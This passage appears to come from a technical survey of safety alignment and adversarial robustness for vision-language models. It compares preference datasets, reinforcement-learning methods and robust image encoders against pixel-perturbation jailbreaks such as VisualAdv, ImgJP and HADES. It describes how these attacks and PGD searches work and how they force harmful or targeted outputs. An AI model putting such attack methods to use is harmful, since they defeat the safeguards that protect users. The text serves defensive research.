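Here b is the allowed cost and α is a step size. While answers are too unsafe, μ grows and safety counts for more. Once the average cost drops below b, μ shrinks and helpfulness counts for more. Without the upper limit on μ, the LVLMs sometimes collapsed during training. In the training run plotted in the paper, μ rose quickly to the limit, stayed there for a while, oscillated and then fell to zero.

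The team compared an adjustable weight μ with fixed values on Qwen2-VL-7B. With a fixed weight, results depended heavily on the value chosen, and extreme values produced gibberish. The model trained with the adjustable weight won about 70% of comparisons with the original model on both safety and helpfulness, regardless of the weight's starting value.

Training only for safety produced safer models. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, DPO with the safety labels won 78% of safety comparisons with the original model, averaged over five tests. The two-score method, *Safe RLHF-V*, won 68%, but it also won 75% of helpfulness comparisons. GPT-4o judged all of these comparisons, and a win means only that it preferred one answer to the other, so the win rates don't measure how many answers were still unsafe.

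Safety was also harder to learn. With 5,000 pairs, the reward model matched the labels 82.2% of the time, but the cost model matched them only 54.5% of the time, barely better than guessing. With 30,000 pairs, the cost model reached 80.4%.

### Pairs of images instead of pairs of answers

SPA-VL and BeaverTails-V both keep the image and question fixed and vary the answer. Ratings from Wu and colleagues showed that many of the questions look unsafe even without the image, so a model can learn which answer to prefer while ignoring the image. ContraSafe-VL (October 2026) is designed to prevent this. It includes 10,115 pairs in which the question stays the same but the image changes enough to reverse the safety label. The full dataset has 53,101 items in 12 risk categories, of which 28,676 are unsafe and 24,425 are safe.

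Wu and colleagues built a set of questions that become unsafe only when paired with an image. For example, a question about how to configure "these attachments" to shoot a group of people from a long distance is harmless with a photo of camera lenses but alarming with a photo of rifle parts. They collected examples from people who had tried to provoke unsafe answers, then used a large Qwen model to write similar ones. They kept a question only if it looked safe alone and unsafe with its image. They also wrote safe questions whose images an editor could make dangerous.

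An image-editing model then changed some pictures from unsafe to safe and others from safe to unsafe. If all the edits had gone one way, a model could have learned to spot traces of editing instead of danger. Three models voted on the safety of each version, and the team discarded any pair whose label didn't flip.

Every item also has two answers. Nine LVLMs each wrote a candidate, and two reward models scored the candidates for harmlessness and helpfulness. The total was

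S = w · harmlessness + (1 − w) · helpfulness,

with w at 0.8 or 0.9 depending on the model in training. The candidate with the highest total became the chosen answer, and the rejected one was a random pick from the other eight. Some rejected answers must therefore be nearly as good as the chosen ones.

Training adds a second loss, called CoPO, to the DPO loss. With r as before, but now written to show the image,

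L_CoPO = −log σ(β · [r(y; image, question) − r(y; other image, question)]).

The answer y is the one chosen for the first image. If that image shows camera lenses, y is advice on photography, and the loss falls as the advice becomes more likely with the lenses than with the rifle parts. If it shows the rifle parts, y is a refusal, and the loss falls as the refusal becomes more likely with the rifle parts than with the lenses. A model can't lower the loss by becoming more cautious overall, because that would make a refusal more likely with both images. If the refusal's probability rose by the same factor for each, the difference in log-probability would not change.

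### Five datasets from one starting model

Wu and colleagues compared ContraSafe-VL with four other preference datasets, SPA-VL, Safe RLHF-V, RLHF-V and MM-RLHF, on three base models. They first fine-tuned each base model on 20,000 of ContraSafe-VL's chosen answers, then trained a copy of the fine-tuned model on each preference dataset with the same settings. RLHF-V contains answers in which people corrected hallucinated passages, and MM-RLHF is a more general set of preferences.

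The table gives the share of harmless answers to unsafe requests, averaged over eight benchmarks and three random seeds. The last two columns apply only to Qwen3-VL-8B. One gives its average excluding JailBreakV, and the other gives its mean score on three tests of general ability.

| Training | Qwen2-VL-7B | InternVL3.5-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B, without JailBreakV | Qwen3-VL-8B, ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
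| None | 71.49 | 80.84 | 92.03 | 96.60 | 66.27 |
| Supervised only | 87.14 | 88.98 | 90.52 | 94.42 | 64.57 |
| + RLHF-V | 87.18 | 89.36 | 90.23 | 94.39 | 63.75 |
| + MM-RLHF | 95.46 | 93.94 | 93.03 | 96.83 | 62.29 |
| + SPA-VL | 93.77 | 94.58 | 95.27 | 96.84 | 62.27 |
| + Safe RLHF-V | 93.71 | 96.14 | 94.77 | 97.75 | 63.31 |
| + ContraSafe-VL | 96.89 | 96.93 | 96.35 | 98.74 | 65.72 |

ContraSafe-VL has the best average on all three models. It leads the second-best dataset by 1.4 points on Qwen2-VL (MM-RLHF), 0.8 on InternVL (Safe RLHF-V) and 1.1 on Qwen3-VL (SPA-VL). A developer who already has one of these runner-up datasets would have little reason to switch based on these averages alone.

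On Qwen3-VL, the untrained model was already safe on seven of the eight benchmarks, and supervised tuning made it slightly worse. More than half of ContraSafe-VL's gain over the untrained model comes from JailBreakV, where the score rose from 60.00 to 79.64. SPA-VL scored higher on that benchmark, at 84.29. Without JailBreakV, Safe RLHF-V moves into second place and ContraSafe-VL's total gain shrinks to about two points.

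RLHF-V hardly changed any of the three models, which makes sense because correcting a wrong description of a picture teaches a model nothing about harmful requests. In the *Safe RLHF-V* tests, Qwen2-VL trained on RLHF-V lost the safety comparison with the original model on all five benchmarks. That study also applied MM-RLHF's training method with different labels. On VLSBench, LLaVA-1.6's answers won 72% of safety comparisons after training on safety labels and 44% after training on helpfulness labels.

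Training on ContraSafe-VL mostly preserved general ability. It lowered Qwen3-VL's score by about half a point, while the other preference sets lowered it by roughly 2.5 to 4 points. But on Qwen2-VL, its average of 45.96 was below the original model's 46.92 and below that of every other preference set except SPA-VL.

Wu and colleagues measured over-refusal on harmless requests with sensitive pictures from MOSSBench and VLSU. Preference training can make models refuse more of these requests, but Wu and colleagues report that ContraSafe-VL balanced safety and over-refusal better than the other datasets. Their Qwen2-VL results suggest how this balance changes with the amount of preference data.

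| Preference items | Safe answers | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 87.90% | 4.06% |
| 5,000 | 91.35% | 5.01% |
| 10,000 | 93.21% | 7.02% |
| 20,000 | 95.85% | 8.86% |
| 30,000 | 96.73% | 8.46% |
| 50,000 | 96.40% | 7.21% |
| All 53,101 | 96.89% | 6.26% |

Safety levels off at around 20,000 to 30,000 items, much as it did with SPA-VL, but over-refusal keeps falling after that. The model may first learn to be careful and only later learn when care is unnecessary. A team that stopped at 20,000 items to save computing time would get most of the safety but more over-refusal than if it had used more data.

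### How fair the comparison is

Wu and colleagues ran the comparison on their own dataset, and several of their choices may have favored it. Every run starts from a model already tuned on ContraSafe-VL's answers. Runs on the other datasets therefore begin with a safer model, but only ContraSafe-VL continues with answers in a familiar style. Runs from models without this tuning would have shown how much this matters.

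Only ContraSafe-VL used the extra loss, since the other datasets have no paired images. The table therefore compares one dataset trained with that loss to four trained without it. An ablation on Qwen2-VL partly separates the effects of the data and the loss. Removing both the image pairs and CoPO worsened the balance between safety and over-refusal. Keeping CoPO but replacing each rejected image with a crop of the preferred one also worsened it, which suggests that the edited images contribute to the improvement. Neither test shows whether the answers in ContraSafe-VL are better than those in SPA-VL.

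The judge is the most serious problem, because SingGuard-8B helped label the training data and then scored every safety test. A model trained on those labels could gain about a point by learning how SingGuard in particular classifies harm, which is about the size of the lead. The gains over untrained Qwen2-VL and InternVL are too large for this to explain, but the ranking of the top datasets is much less certain.

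### Reinforcement learning for safe reasoning

DPO learns from answers that other models wrote earlier. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes several answers to the same prompt, a scorer rates them, and each answer gets an advantage

A = (its reward − the group's average) / the group's standard deviation.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. The reward can also cover the reasoning a model writes before its answer.

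For *SaFeR-VLM*, Yi, Wang and colleagues (2025) started with about 159,000 items from SPA-VL, BeaverTails-V and a third dataset. They had seven LVLMs answer each item three times and kept 10,000 items where answer quality was middling and varied a lot. In training, if a reward model marks an answer unsafe, the LVLM has to explain what was wrong and try again, and the corrected answer earns the reward.

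They added the parts one at a time on Qwen2.5-VL-3B. GPT-4o-mini graded the reasoning and the answer separately. The safety scores are the share that earned the top grade, and the helpfulness scores are the share that earned one of the top two grades.

| Reward | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 35.81 | 48.25 |
| Answer only | 58.56 | 71.21 |
| Reasoning only | 57.66 | 71.40 |
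| Answer and reasoning | 63.83 | 75.16 |
| Both, with correction of unsafe answers | 70.15 | 78.97 |

Rewarding the answer alone accounts for about two thirds of the safety gain. Rewarding the reasoning as well adds 5 points, and the correction step adds another 6. Two of the six benchmarks come from datasets that also supplied training items. The improvement isn't limited to those datasets, since safety on SIUO, which supplied no training items, rose from 11.68 to 41.92.

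Rong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGRPO*, replaced the reward model with rules. The LVLM describes the image, then tags the image, the text and their combination as safe or unsafe before it answers. GPT-5 had labeled 3,000 training items in the same three ways. The reward is

R = format · (0.5 · tags + 0.5 · behavior).

The format score is 1 if the output has the right structure and 0 otherwise. The tag score is 0 if the combined tag is wrong. If it is right, the tag score is 0.5, plus 0.25 for each of the other two tags that is right. The behavior score is 1 if the combined tag is right and the model refuses or answers accordingly. A model that tags the combination and the image correctly, mislabels the text and rightly refuses would earn 0.5 · 0.75 + 0.5 · 1 = 0.875. Tying the behavior score to the combined tag directly addresses a failure seen in VisionReasoner, whose reasoning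 often supported a refusal that the model did not give.

On Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking, reinforcement learning raised the share of safe answers to FigStep from 88.08% to 99.60% and slightly lowered refusals of harmless MOSSBench questions, from 27.00% to 24.33%. Supervised tuning on VLGuard raised those refusals to 98.33%, and tuning on Think-in-Safety, which includes written reasoning, raised them to 68.67%. The VLGuard figure is far worse than anything Zong and colleagues saw. Their dataset's answers contain no reasoning, so tuning a model that normally reasons first on them may have damaged more than its judgment of risk. The three methods also use different data, so reinforcement learning may not explain all of the difference in results.

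*Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026) shows the effect of the training method more clearly, because it rewards only answers and keeps the data, scorer and base model fixed. Like *Safe RLHF-V*, it uses penalty weights that rise while the model exceeds a limit, here 10% for harmful help and 10% for over-refusal. Han found that simply adding these weights to GRPO doesn't work, for two reasons.

The first problem is that GRPO's normalization cancels the penalty on answers to harmful prompts. If h is the scorer's estimate that such an answer gives harmful help, the reward with penalty μ is 1 − (1 + μ) · h. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which also contains the factor 1 + μ, so the factor cancels. Han fixed this by standardizing the reward and the penalty separately before applying the weight.

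The other problem was the scorer, a small open model that ranked answers well but overestimated the refusal rate by 16 percentage points. The limit on refusals of harmless requests was 10%, so the model being trained could not meet it even by refusing none. The penalty on refusals therefore kept rising, although the true over-refusal rate was about 2%, and it worked against the safety training. Correcting the scorer took a few hundred labeled answers.

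Han tested Qwen3-VL-2B on 1,037 harmful prompts, with three training runs per method. A separate judge, never used as a reward, counted the harmful answers.

| Training | Harmful answers | Harmful answers, HADES | Harmless MOSSBench requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1% | 48.4% | 3.0% |
| Standard GRPO | 8.9% | 28.9% | 1.3% |
| Limits, uncorrected scorer | 7.6% | 23.6% | 2.7% |
| Limits, corrected scorer | 4.8% | 12.8% | 4.0% |

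The corrected version beat standard GRPO in every run, and training did not use HADES. The over-refusal test has only 100 questions, so the rise from 1.3% to 4.0% is about three more refusals. The judge also supplied the labels for correcting the scorer. When Han used another model's labels instead, in a variant without standardization, the harm rate was 6.6% rather than 6.1%, so this overlap made little difference. An 8B model already met the limits before training, and the corrected method left it unchanged.

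Han also tested a baseline that many papers omit, a system prompt telling the untrained 2B model to decline harmful requests. Harmful answers fell to 5.0%, and to 12.4% on HADES, almost the same as with the best trained model. But the prompted model refused 25% of the harmless MOSSBench requests, compared with 4% after training.

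## Adversarial training against altered images

Safety fine-tuning, unlearning and most preference optimization don't change the vision encoder. Ye and colleagues point out that a frozen encoder has no defense of its own against altered images. Adversarial training addresses this weakness by altering images during training and teaching the model to handle them.

### Two nested steps

Let x be an image, q a question, y the correct answer, δ a change to the pixels and θ the model's weights. Adversarial training looks for

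min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(θ; x + δ, q, y) ], with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

L is the ordinary loss, −log p(y | image, question). The inner step searches for the small change to the image that raises the loss most. The outer step then updates the weights to lower the loss on that altered image. Both steps repeat for each batch, so the attack always targets the current weights.

The condition ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε keeps the change to every color value within the perturbation budget ε. At ε = 4/255, a pixel with red, green and blue values of (120, 64, 200) can become anything from (116, 60, 196) to (124, 68, 204). The version of CLIP in LLaVA-1.5 takes images of 336 by 336 pixels, which have 338,688 color values, and the attacker can change each one separately. Together, these small changes can have a large effect on the encoder's output.

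Nobody can find the exact worst change for a network this large. The usual approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats

x′ ← the nearest image within ε of x to [ x′ + η · sign(gradient of L at x′) ].

With a step size η of 1/255, each step moves every color value up or down by one, and any value that exceeds the budget returns to the limit. Each step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, so training typically uses three to ten steps. Evaluators can run a hundred or even ten thousand, so a model may resist the attacks it trained on and still fail against one with more steps.

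### FARE keeps the new encoder close to the old one

An earlier method, TeCoA, trained CLIP to classify altered ImageNet photographs correctly. Schlarmann and colleagues saw two problems with using the resulting encoder in an LVLM. First, the training compared images only with ImageNet's class names, so it could distort how the encoder represented everything else. Second, it used cosine similarity, which does not depend on the vectors' length. LVLMs use the full vectors, so a change in length can disrupt the language model's output even if the classifier still works.

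FARE needs no class names. For an encoder φ in training and a frozen copy φ_org of the original, it minimizes

L_FARE = max over z of ‖φ(z) − φ_org(x)‖², with ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε.

The new encoder's output for an altered image z should match the old encoder's output for the clean image. Since z can also be the clean image itself, a small loss guarantees that the output for the clean image has barely changed. A developer can therefore put the new encoder into a finished LVLM without retraining the projector or language model.

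Schlarmann and colleagues trained on ImageNet for two epochs, with ten attack steps per image, and estimated that this took about 0.2% of the compute used for CLIP's original training. That figure is plausible, since roughly 1.3 million images, seen twice with eleven passes each time, come to 28 million passes, while CLIP's training processed 12.8 billion images.

The table gives their results for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Caption scores use CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption matches human-written ones and can exceed 100. The other columns show accuracy in percent. TextVQA consists of questions about words in photographs.

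| Encoder | COCO captions, clean | COCO captions, 4/255 | VQAv2, clean | VQAv2, 4/255 | TextVQA, clean | TextVQA, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 115.5 | 3.1 | 74.5 | 0.0 | 37.1 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 88.3 | 35.3 | 63.2 | 31.7 | 20.7 | 9.3 |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 109.9 | 31.0 | 71.7 | 23.0 | 31.9 | 9.1 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 102.4 | 40.9 | 68.3 | 30.5 | 27.6 | 10.9 |

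FARE is much more robust than plain CLIP, but even its more robust version loses 60% of its caption score under attack. Raising the perturbation budget in training from 2/255 to 4/255 makes the encoder more resistant to attack but moves it further from CLIP on clean images.

FARE defends much better against attacks that try to force a particular sentence. Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make LLaVA output six target texts, such as advice to sell stocks or a link to visit, on 25 images each. Such attacks could harm users who upload a picture that someone else has altered. With plain CLIP, all 150 attempts succeeded, even at 2/255. With the FARE encoder trained at 4/255, none did at either budget. The attack ran for 10,000 steps and was much weaker with 500, so a shorter test would have made plain CLIP look safer than it is. Forcing an exact sentence is harder than spoiling a caption, which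 probably explains why FARE blocks the first attack completely and the second only in part.

Replacing the encoder also protects against images altered to attack another model. Images crafted against OpenFlamingo, an LVLM that uses CLIP, reduced LLaVA's caption score to 25.5. With the 4/255 FARE encoder, LLaVA scored 108.8 on the same images. However, an attacker who knew about FARE could craft images against it instead, since its weights are public.

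### Sim-CLIP, Sim-CLIP+ and AdPO

In *Sim-CLIP*, Hossain and Imteaj compare the encoder's outputs for the clean and altered images by cosine similarity. If R_c is the output for the clean image and R_p the output for the altered one, the loss is

L = −½ · [ cos(R_p, stop(R_c)) + cos(R_c, stop(R_p)) ].

The stop function treats its argument as a constant, so each term moves only one of the two outputs. This matters because an encoder that gave every image the same vector would have perfect cosine similarity. FARE doesn't have that problem because its target comes from a frozen encoder. Sim-CLIP has no frozen target and stays near the original CLIP only because training starts there and lasts for two passes through ImageNet at a low learning rate.

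Hossain and Imteaj argue that FARE's loss puts pixel-level similarity ahead of meaning, which is hard to accept because FARE measures the distance between encoder outputs, not pixels. They also argue that squared distances become uninformative in spaces with many dimensions. This criticism has some merit, but cosine similarity lets the length of the vectors drift, a drawback that Schlarmann and colleagues identified.

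In Hossain and Imteaj's tests on LLaVA, Sim-CLIP scored higher than FARE on COCO captions, both without an attack (122.3 against 119.4) and under attack at 8/255 (44.3 against 41.6). Their attack seems to have been fairly weak, though. They report a caption score of 83.5 for FARE at 4/255, about twice the 40.9 that Schlarmann and colleagues found for the same method, model and budget. The clean scores differ too, so the set-ups weren't identical, but a weaker attack probably explains most of the gap.

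Sim-CLIP+ uses the same loss to defend against jailbreaks. Hossain and Imteaj reasoned that an attacker who alters an image to break refusals relies on the same gradients as one who alters it to spoil a caption, so the same training should help. They chose two such attacks, ImgJP and VisualAdv. ImgJP searches for an image that makes the model begin its answers with agreement, while VisualAdv searches for one that makes 66 derogatory sentences more likely. In both, a single image can work with many different requests. Hossain and Imteaj attribute part of the defense's effect to obscuring the gradients that attackers follow. If that were the main effect, it would be a poor sign, because an attacker can often get around a hidden gradient by crafting the image on another model.

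*AdPO* (2025) applies preference optimization to the encoder. It trains the model to favor the correct output for a clean image over the output that an altered image produces. The paper argues that earlier methods lose accuracy on clean images because they pursue a single target. This criticism of FARE is partly fair, since its loss protects the clean image only indirectly, because the inner step always picks the altered version with the largest error. AdPO makes clean accuracy a separate objective.

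### Encoders trained on altered images from the start

FARE, Sim-CLIP and AdPO all make an existing CLIP encoder more robust. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) instead tests LLaVA models built around encoders that learned from altered images throughout their training. These were public encoders trained by other researchers. The AdvXLCLIP encoders learned to match images with text on web-scale data. The AdvXL encoders had the same kind of training and were then trained to classify ImageNet images. A smaller network, ViT-B/16, was trained only on ImageNet.

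Malik and colleagues also used a stronger attack than most earlier studies did. Their basic attack runs for 100 steps and tries to move the model away from one correct caption or answer. Their strongest attack uses several correct captions or answers in turn, sets aside the images on which it has already succeeded, and attacks the rest again at higher numerical precision.

The table shows results at 8/255. Caption scores are averaged over two datasets and question scores over four, with 500 images from each dataset.

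| Encoder | Images in adversarial training | Captions, clean | Captions, basic attack | Captions, strongest attack | Questions, clean | Questions, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | None | 100.34 | 5.06 | 1.09 | 54.55 | 0 |
| FARE | ImageNet | 87.56 | 38.98 | 13.03 | 48.54 | 14.19 |
| Sim-CLIP | ImageNet | 85.63 | 30.26 | 11.18 | 46.37 | 13.12 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 54.33 | 20.32 | 7.26 | 36.60 | 10.12 |
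| AdvXL-G | Web data, then ImageNet | 85.71 | 56.25 | 34.39 | 45.81 | 22.40 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | Web data | 96.10 | 64.10 | 41.57 | 51.86 | 25.92 |

AdvXLCLIP-L scores three times as high as FARE on captions under the strongest attack and does better on clean images. It is the same size as the CLIP encoder, so a larger network can't explain the lead. AdvXL-G does worse after its extra ImageNet training, perhaps because learning to sort images into fixed classes discards details that captions need. A larger encoder, AdvXLCLIP-H, scores slightly higher than plain CLIP on clean COCO captions (122.66 against 121.30) and scores 57.23 under the strongest attack.

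FARE's caption score falls from 38.98 to 13.03 under a more thorough attack with the same budget. Robustness figures from different papers therefore mean little without a description of the attack. When Malik and colleagues retrained FARE and Sim-CLIP at the higher image resolution, FARE scored higher on both averages, the reverse of what Hossain and Imteaj reported. Sim-CLIP still led on two of the four question sets.

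AdPO improved on FARE both with and without an attack, but Malik and colleagues found that it remained similarly limited against the strongest one.

Training a whole LVLM to try out one encoder is expensive, so the team also developed a quick test. They froze each robust encoder, trained a single matrix to map its output onto CLIP's, and checked whether the mapped output could still be used to classify altered images with text labels. The encoders trained on web-scale data did well and those trained only on ImageNet did not, which matched their later ranking inside LLaVA. This is encouraging, but the team tested too few encoders to show that the method reliably predicts performance in a full LVLM.

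### Why staying close to CLIP limits robustness

Malik and colleagues blame the limited robustness of FARE and similar methods on their need to stay compatible with CLIP. A simple case shows how this could happen. Suppose two pictures, x₁ and x₂, differ by at most 2ε in every color value, but the original CLIP gives them very different vectors. The picture z halfway between them lies within ε of both. FARE's loss therefore pulls the output for z toward two different targets, and whatever the encoder does,

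the larger of the two errors ≥ ½ · ‖φ_org(x₁) − φ_org(x₂)‖.

Real photographs of different things are rarely this close, so the inequality only illustrates the problem. More generally, some of the information in CLIP's vectors depends on faint detail in the image, which an attacker can overwrite. No encoder can recover that information from the altered image, yet FARE's loss still penalizes the encoder for failing to reproduce it. An encoder trained on altered images from the start can rely on features that survive the attack.

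The experiments don't show whether this is the main reason. AdvXLCLIP-L doesn't have the constraint, but it also had far more adversarial training than FARE. Sim-CLIP's loss doesn't use the original CLIP, yet it did no better than FARE, which suggests that the amount of training also matters. Training with FARE's loss on AdvXLCLIP-L's web-scale images would separate the two explanations.

FARE's poor results seem to come from the encoder itself, not from the rest of LLaVA failing to adapt to it. When Malik and colleagues fully fine-tuned the language model around the FARE encoder, the COCO caption score under the strongest attack was 18.03, against 17.91 in their main comparison, so retraining the parts after the encoder didn't help.

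Adding a robust encoder beside a fragile one doesn't work, because the attacker can target the fragile one. LLaVA with AdvXL-G scored 75.58 on COCO captions under the basic attack at 8/255, but only 10.88 with AdvXL-G and plain CLIP together. Developers who combine several encoders to get more visual detail would need to make all of them robust.

### Adversarial training of the whole model

The nested objective can also be applied to the projector and language model. Malik and colleagues kept the encoder frozen and used adversarial training during LLaVA's instruction-tuning stage, with a budget of 4/255 and three attack steps per image. The table again shows results for the strongest attack at 8/255.

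| Encoder | Adversarial instruction tuning | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | No | 100.34 | 1.09 | 54.55 | 0 |
| CLIP | Yes | 54.83 | 0 | 36.55 | 0 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | No | 96.10 | 41.57 | 51.86 | 25.92 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | Yes | 92.11 | 43.47 | 49.44 | 30.19 |

With plain CLIP, adversarial training nearly halved the caption score on clean images and did not improve robustness. Even under the basic attack at 4/255, it lowered the score from 9.58 to 3.32. The likely reason is that altered images make CLIP's output close to meaningless, so the language model can't recover the image content from it. The easiest way for the language model to lower the loss is to rely less on the image and write captions that fit most photographs, which it then also does for clean images.

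With a robust encoder, the altered image still carries usable information that the rest of the model can learn from. The gains are small, about two points on captions and four on questions, and scores on clean images fall by four and two and a half points respectively. Most of the robustness comes from the encoder, so a developer with limited compute should probably choose a better encoder before trying adversarial instruction tuning, which requires several extra passes through the full model for every example.

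More adversarial training didn't help much either. Adding it to the first stage, where the projector learns to align images with text, slightly lowered the caption score under attack, to 42.0, and slightly raised the question score, to 30.7. Using five attack steps per image instead of three didn't help. Updating the encoder during instruction tuning reduced the caption score under attack to 35.1. Instruction tuning uses far less data than the encoder's original training, and it apparently damages some of the robustness the encoder learned then.

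Adding random noise to each image is an inference-phase defense that takes less compute than adversarial training and can help models with a fragile encoder. Malik and colleagues tested it on LLaVA with plain CLIP, and the model's scores under attack rose from near zero to levels comparable with the robust models. Most of the benefit remained when the attacker optimized the image over many random samples of noise. The benefit did not extend to an attacker with full knowledge of the defense, so adversarial training still has an advantage in that case.

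### Harmful answers

Captions and factual questions test whether the model can still read the image, but not whether it refuses harmful requests. To test refusal, Schlarmann and colleagues ran the VisualAdv attack against LLaVA-1.5-7B and counted how many of 40 harmful prompts succeeded.

| Encoder | No alteration | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 12 | 24 | 28 | 36 |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 23 |
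| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 13 | 15 | 16 | 23 |

The robust encoders remove nearly all of the attack's effect for alterations up to 32/255, eight times the largest used in training. But LLaVA still gives harmful answers to about a third of the prompts when the image is unaltered, whichever encoder it uses. Schlarmann and colleagues call the test preliminary and warn that a better attack might do more damage.

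The results for unaltered pictures follow from FARE's design, since the language model receives nearly the same vectors as before and so is no more likely to refuse. The same reasoning applies to FigStep, whose legible instruction needs no hidden pixel changes. An encoder that preserves CLIP's ability to read text also preserves the attack. Robust encoders read text less well, which might weaken FigStep a little, but only by reducing an ability that users want.

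Hossain and Imteaj included one attack of this mixed kind, HADES, which combines a harmful instruction drawn as text, a generated image chosen to be harmful, and altered pixels. They describe Sim-CLIP+ as a defense mainly against pixel changes, and it has no mechanism for handling the text or the generated image.

Malik and colleagues ran a larger test with VisualAdv and about 1,200 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text. An answer counted as toxic if a classifier scored it above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the number of toxic answers.

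| Encoder | 16/255 | 64/255 | 128/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 573 | 503 | 541 |
| FARE | 274 | 299 | 626 |
| Sim-CLIP | 238 | 422 | 454 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 217 | 272 | 271 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, adversarial instruction tuning | 196 | 252 | 261 |

At a perturbation budget of 16/255, every robust encoder at least halves the number of toxic answers. The differences among them grow with the budget, and at 128/255 FARE does worse than plain CLIP. A change of that size can shift a color value by half its range, so a person would easily notice it. This hardly matters to attackers who upload the image themselves, so large budgets are more relevant to jailbreaks than to attacks on unsuspecting users.

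The scores for plain CLIP don't rise steadily with the budget, although a larger budget can only help an attacker who searches well. The search therefore probably didn't find the worst case, and small differences, such as that between 272 and 252, may be noise. The table also has no row for unaltered images, and some of the 196 toxic answers from the most robust model presumably have nothing to do with the attack.

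### Training aimed at refusals

A model needs both a robust reading of the image and a tendency to refuse. One way to combine them is to put the refusal itself inside the nested objective:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of −log p(refusal | x + δ, harmful request) ].

The inner step now searches for the pixel change that makes a refusal least likely, and the outer step makes the refusal more likely on that altered image. As in ordinary safety fine-tuning, training also needs harmless examples.

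ProEAT trains the projector and the language model on altered inputs. Malik and colleagues trained the same two parts, and their model got worse with plain CLIP. ProEAT may not have the same problem, because refusing is much easier to learn than captioning. The model can often tell from the written request alone that it should refuse, even if the image vectors are meaningless. A fragile encoder would still be a problem when the harm appears only in the image, as in VLSBench. An evaluation of ProEAT therefore needs requests that depend on the image and a check on ordinary image understanding.

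Adversary-aware DPO applies the same idea to preference optimization. In its simplest form, this means computing the DPO loss on the altered image and choosing δ to maximize that loss. The method alters hidden states as well as pixels. Changing a hidden state directly takes less computation than searching for an image that produces it, and it can cover disturbances that the pixel search would miss. However, some of those disturbances may not correspond to any possible image, so the model could lose accuracy by learning to resist attacks that nobody can carry out.

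The method also applies adversarial training to the reference model, the copy that DPO compares the trained model with. This could help because a reference that already refuses under attack gives training a much better starting point. For example, an altered image might make an ordinary reference model refuse with a probability of 0.1% and give the harmful answer with a probability of 50%. If training raises the first probability to 2% and lowers the second to 25%, the DPO loss with β = 0.1 falls substantially, from 0.693 to 0.526, yet the model is still far more likely to comply than to refuse.

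If altered images appear mostly with harmful requests during training, both methods could also teach the model to refuse whenever an image contains unusual noise. The model would then do well against pixel attacks but refuse a harmless question about a grainy photograph. Training on altered images paired with harmless questions and ordinary answers would discourage this behavior. Testing only on clean, harmless images would not detect it.

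### Costs on clean and naturally varied images

Robust encoders lose far more accuracy on some datasets than on others. When Schlarmann and colleagues used the encoders as image classifiers, FARE trained at 4/255 averaged 61.1% over 13 datasets, compared with 73.1% for CLIP. It lost only about three points on the everyday objects in STL-10, but on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, accuracy fell from 62.6% to 18.3%. FARE was trained on ImageNet, which consists mostly of ordinary photographs, so a guarantee that the encoder stays close to CLIP on those images may not hold for satellite images or medical scans.

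Robust encoders also do worse on tasks that require fine detail. In the same study, LLaVA's accuracy on TextVQA fell by about a quarter with the 4/255 FARE encoder, compared with a twelfth on general questions. Malik and colleagues found a similar loss, from 42.86% to 31.0%, whereas AdvXLCLIP-L scored 38.98%. Robust encoders also made LLaVA more likely to misjudge whether an object was in the picture, a kind of hallucination that POPE measures. Plain CLIP scored 86.35 on POPE, FARE 77.06 and AdvXLCLIP-L 83.42. Adversarial instruction tuning raised AdvXLCLIP-L's score to 84.80, so such tuning isn't always harmful to ordinary use.

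Training a model to resist the worst small changes to an image mostly doesn't help it handle fog, blur or bad lighting. Malik and colleagues applied 15 kinds of image damage at five levels of severity and measured how much of its caption score each model lost between the mildest level and the most severe.

| Damage to COCO images | CLIP | FARE | AdvXLCLIP-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 14.47% | 84.34% | 60.80% |
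| Snow | 13.59% | 50.21% | 22.73% |
| Low contrast | 31.20% | 93.99% | 94.88% |
| Gaussian noise | 33.88% | 55.67% | 31.17% |
| JPEG compression | 10.66% | 7.73% | 2.98% |

FARE lost more than plain CLIP on 13 of the 15 kinds of damage, and AdvXLCLIP-L lost more on 10. The kind of damage may partly explain this pattern. AdvXLCLIP-L handles noise and compression slightly better than CLIP does, and both change each pixel a little, much like the training attacks. Fog and low contrast change the whole image by far more than 4/255, and they weaken the strong edges and shapes that a robust encoder probably relies on. Malik and colleagues emphasize that their encoders beat FARE and Sim-CLIP here, which is generally true, but the first column matters more to a developer deciding whether to replace CLIP.

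Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, found the same weakness with difficult natural images. They audited 22 models, including four FARE and two TeCoA encoders. One test was ImageNet-A, 7,500 unmodified photographs that a standard classifier gets wrong but people identify about 90% of the time. Another was RTA-100, 1,000 photographs of objects carrying a misleading label, such as a sticker naming something else. The robust encoders averaged 34.17% on ImageNet-A and 31.6% on RTA-100, worse than standard CLIP on both. SigLIP2, a newer encoder without adversarial fine-tuning, did best overall.

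The RTA-100 result seems odd because robust encoders are worse at reading text in images and so should be harder to mislead with it. One possible explanation is that large printed words survive the loss of fine detail better than the features that identify the object, which gives the words more influence. Jia and colleagues tested classification, segmentation and an older kind of question-answering system, so their results apply to LVLMs only indirectly. They also didn't include the AdvXLCLIP encoders, which lose much less performance on clean images than FARE does and might also do better on this test.

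## Added safety modules and closer alignment of images with text

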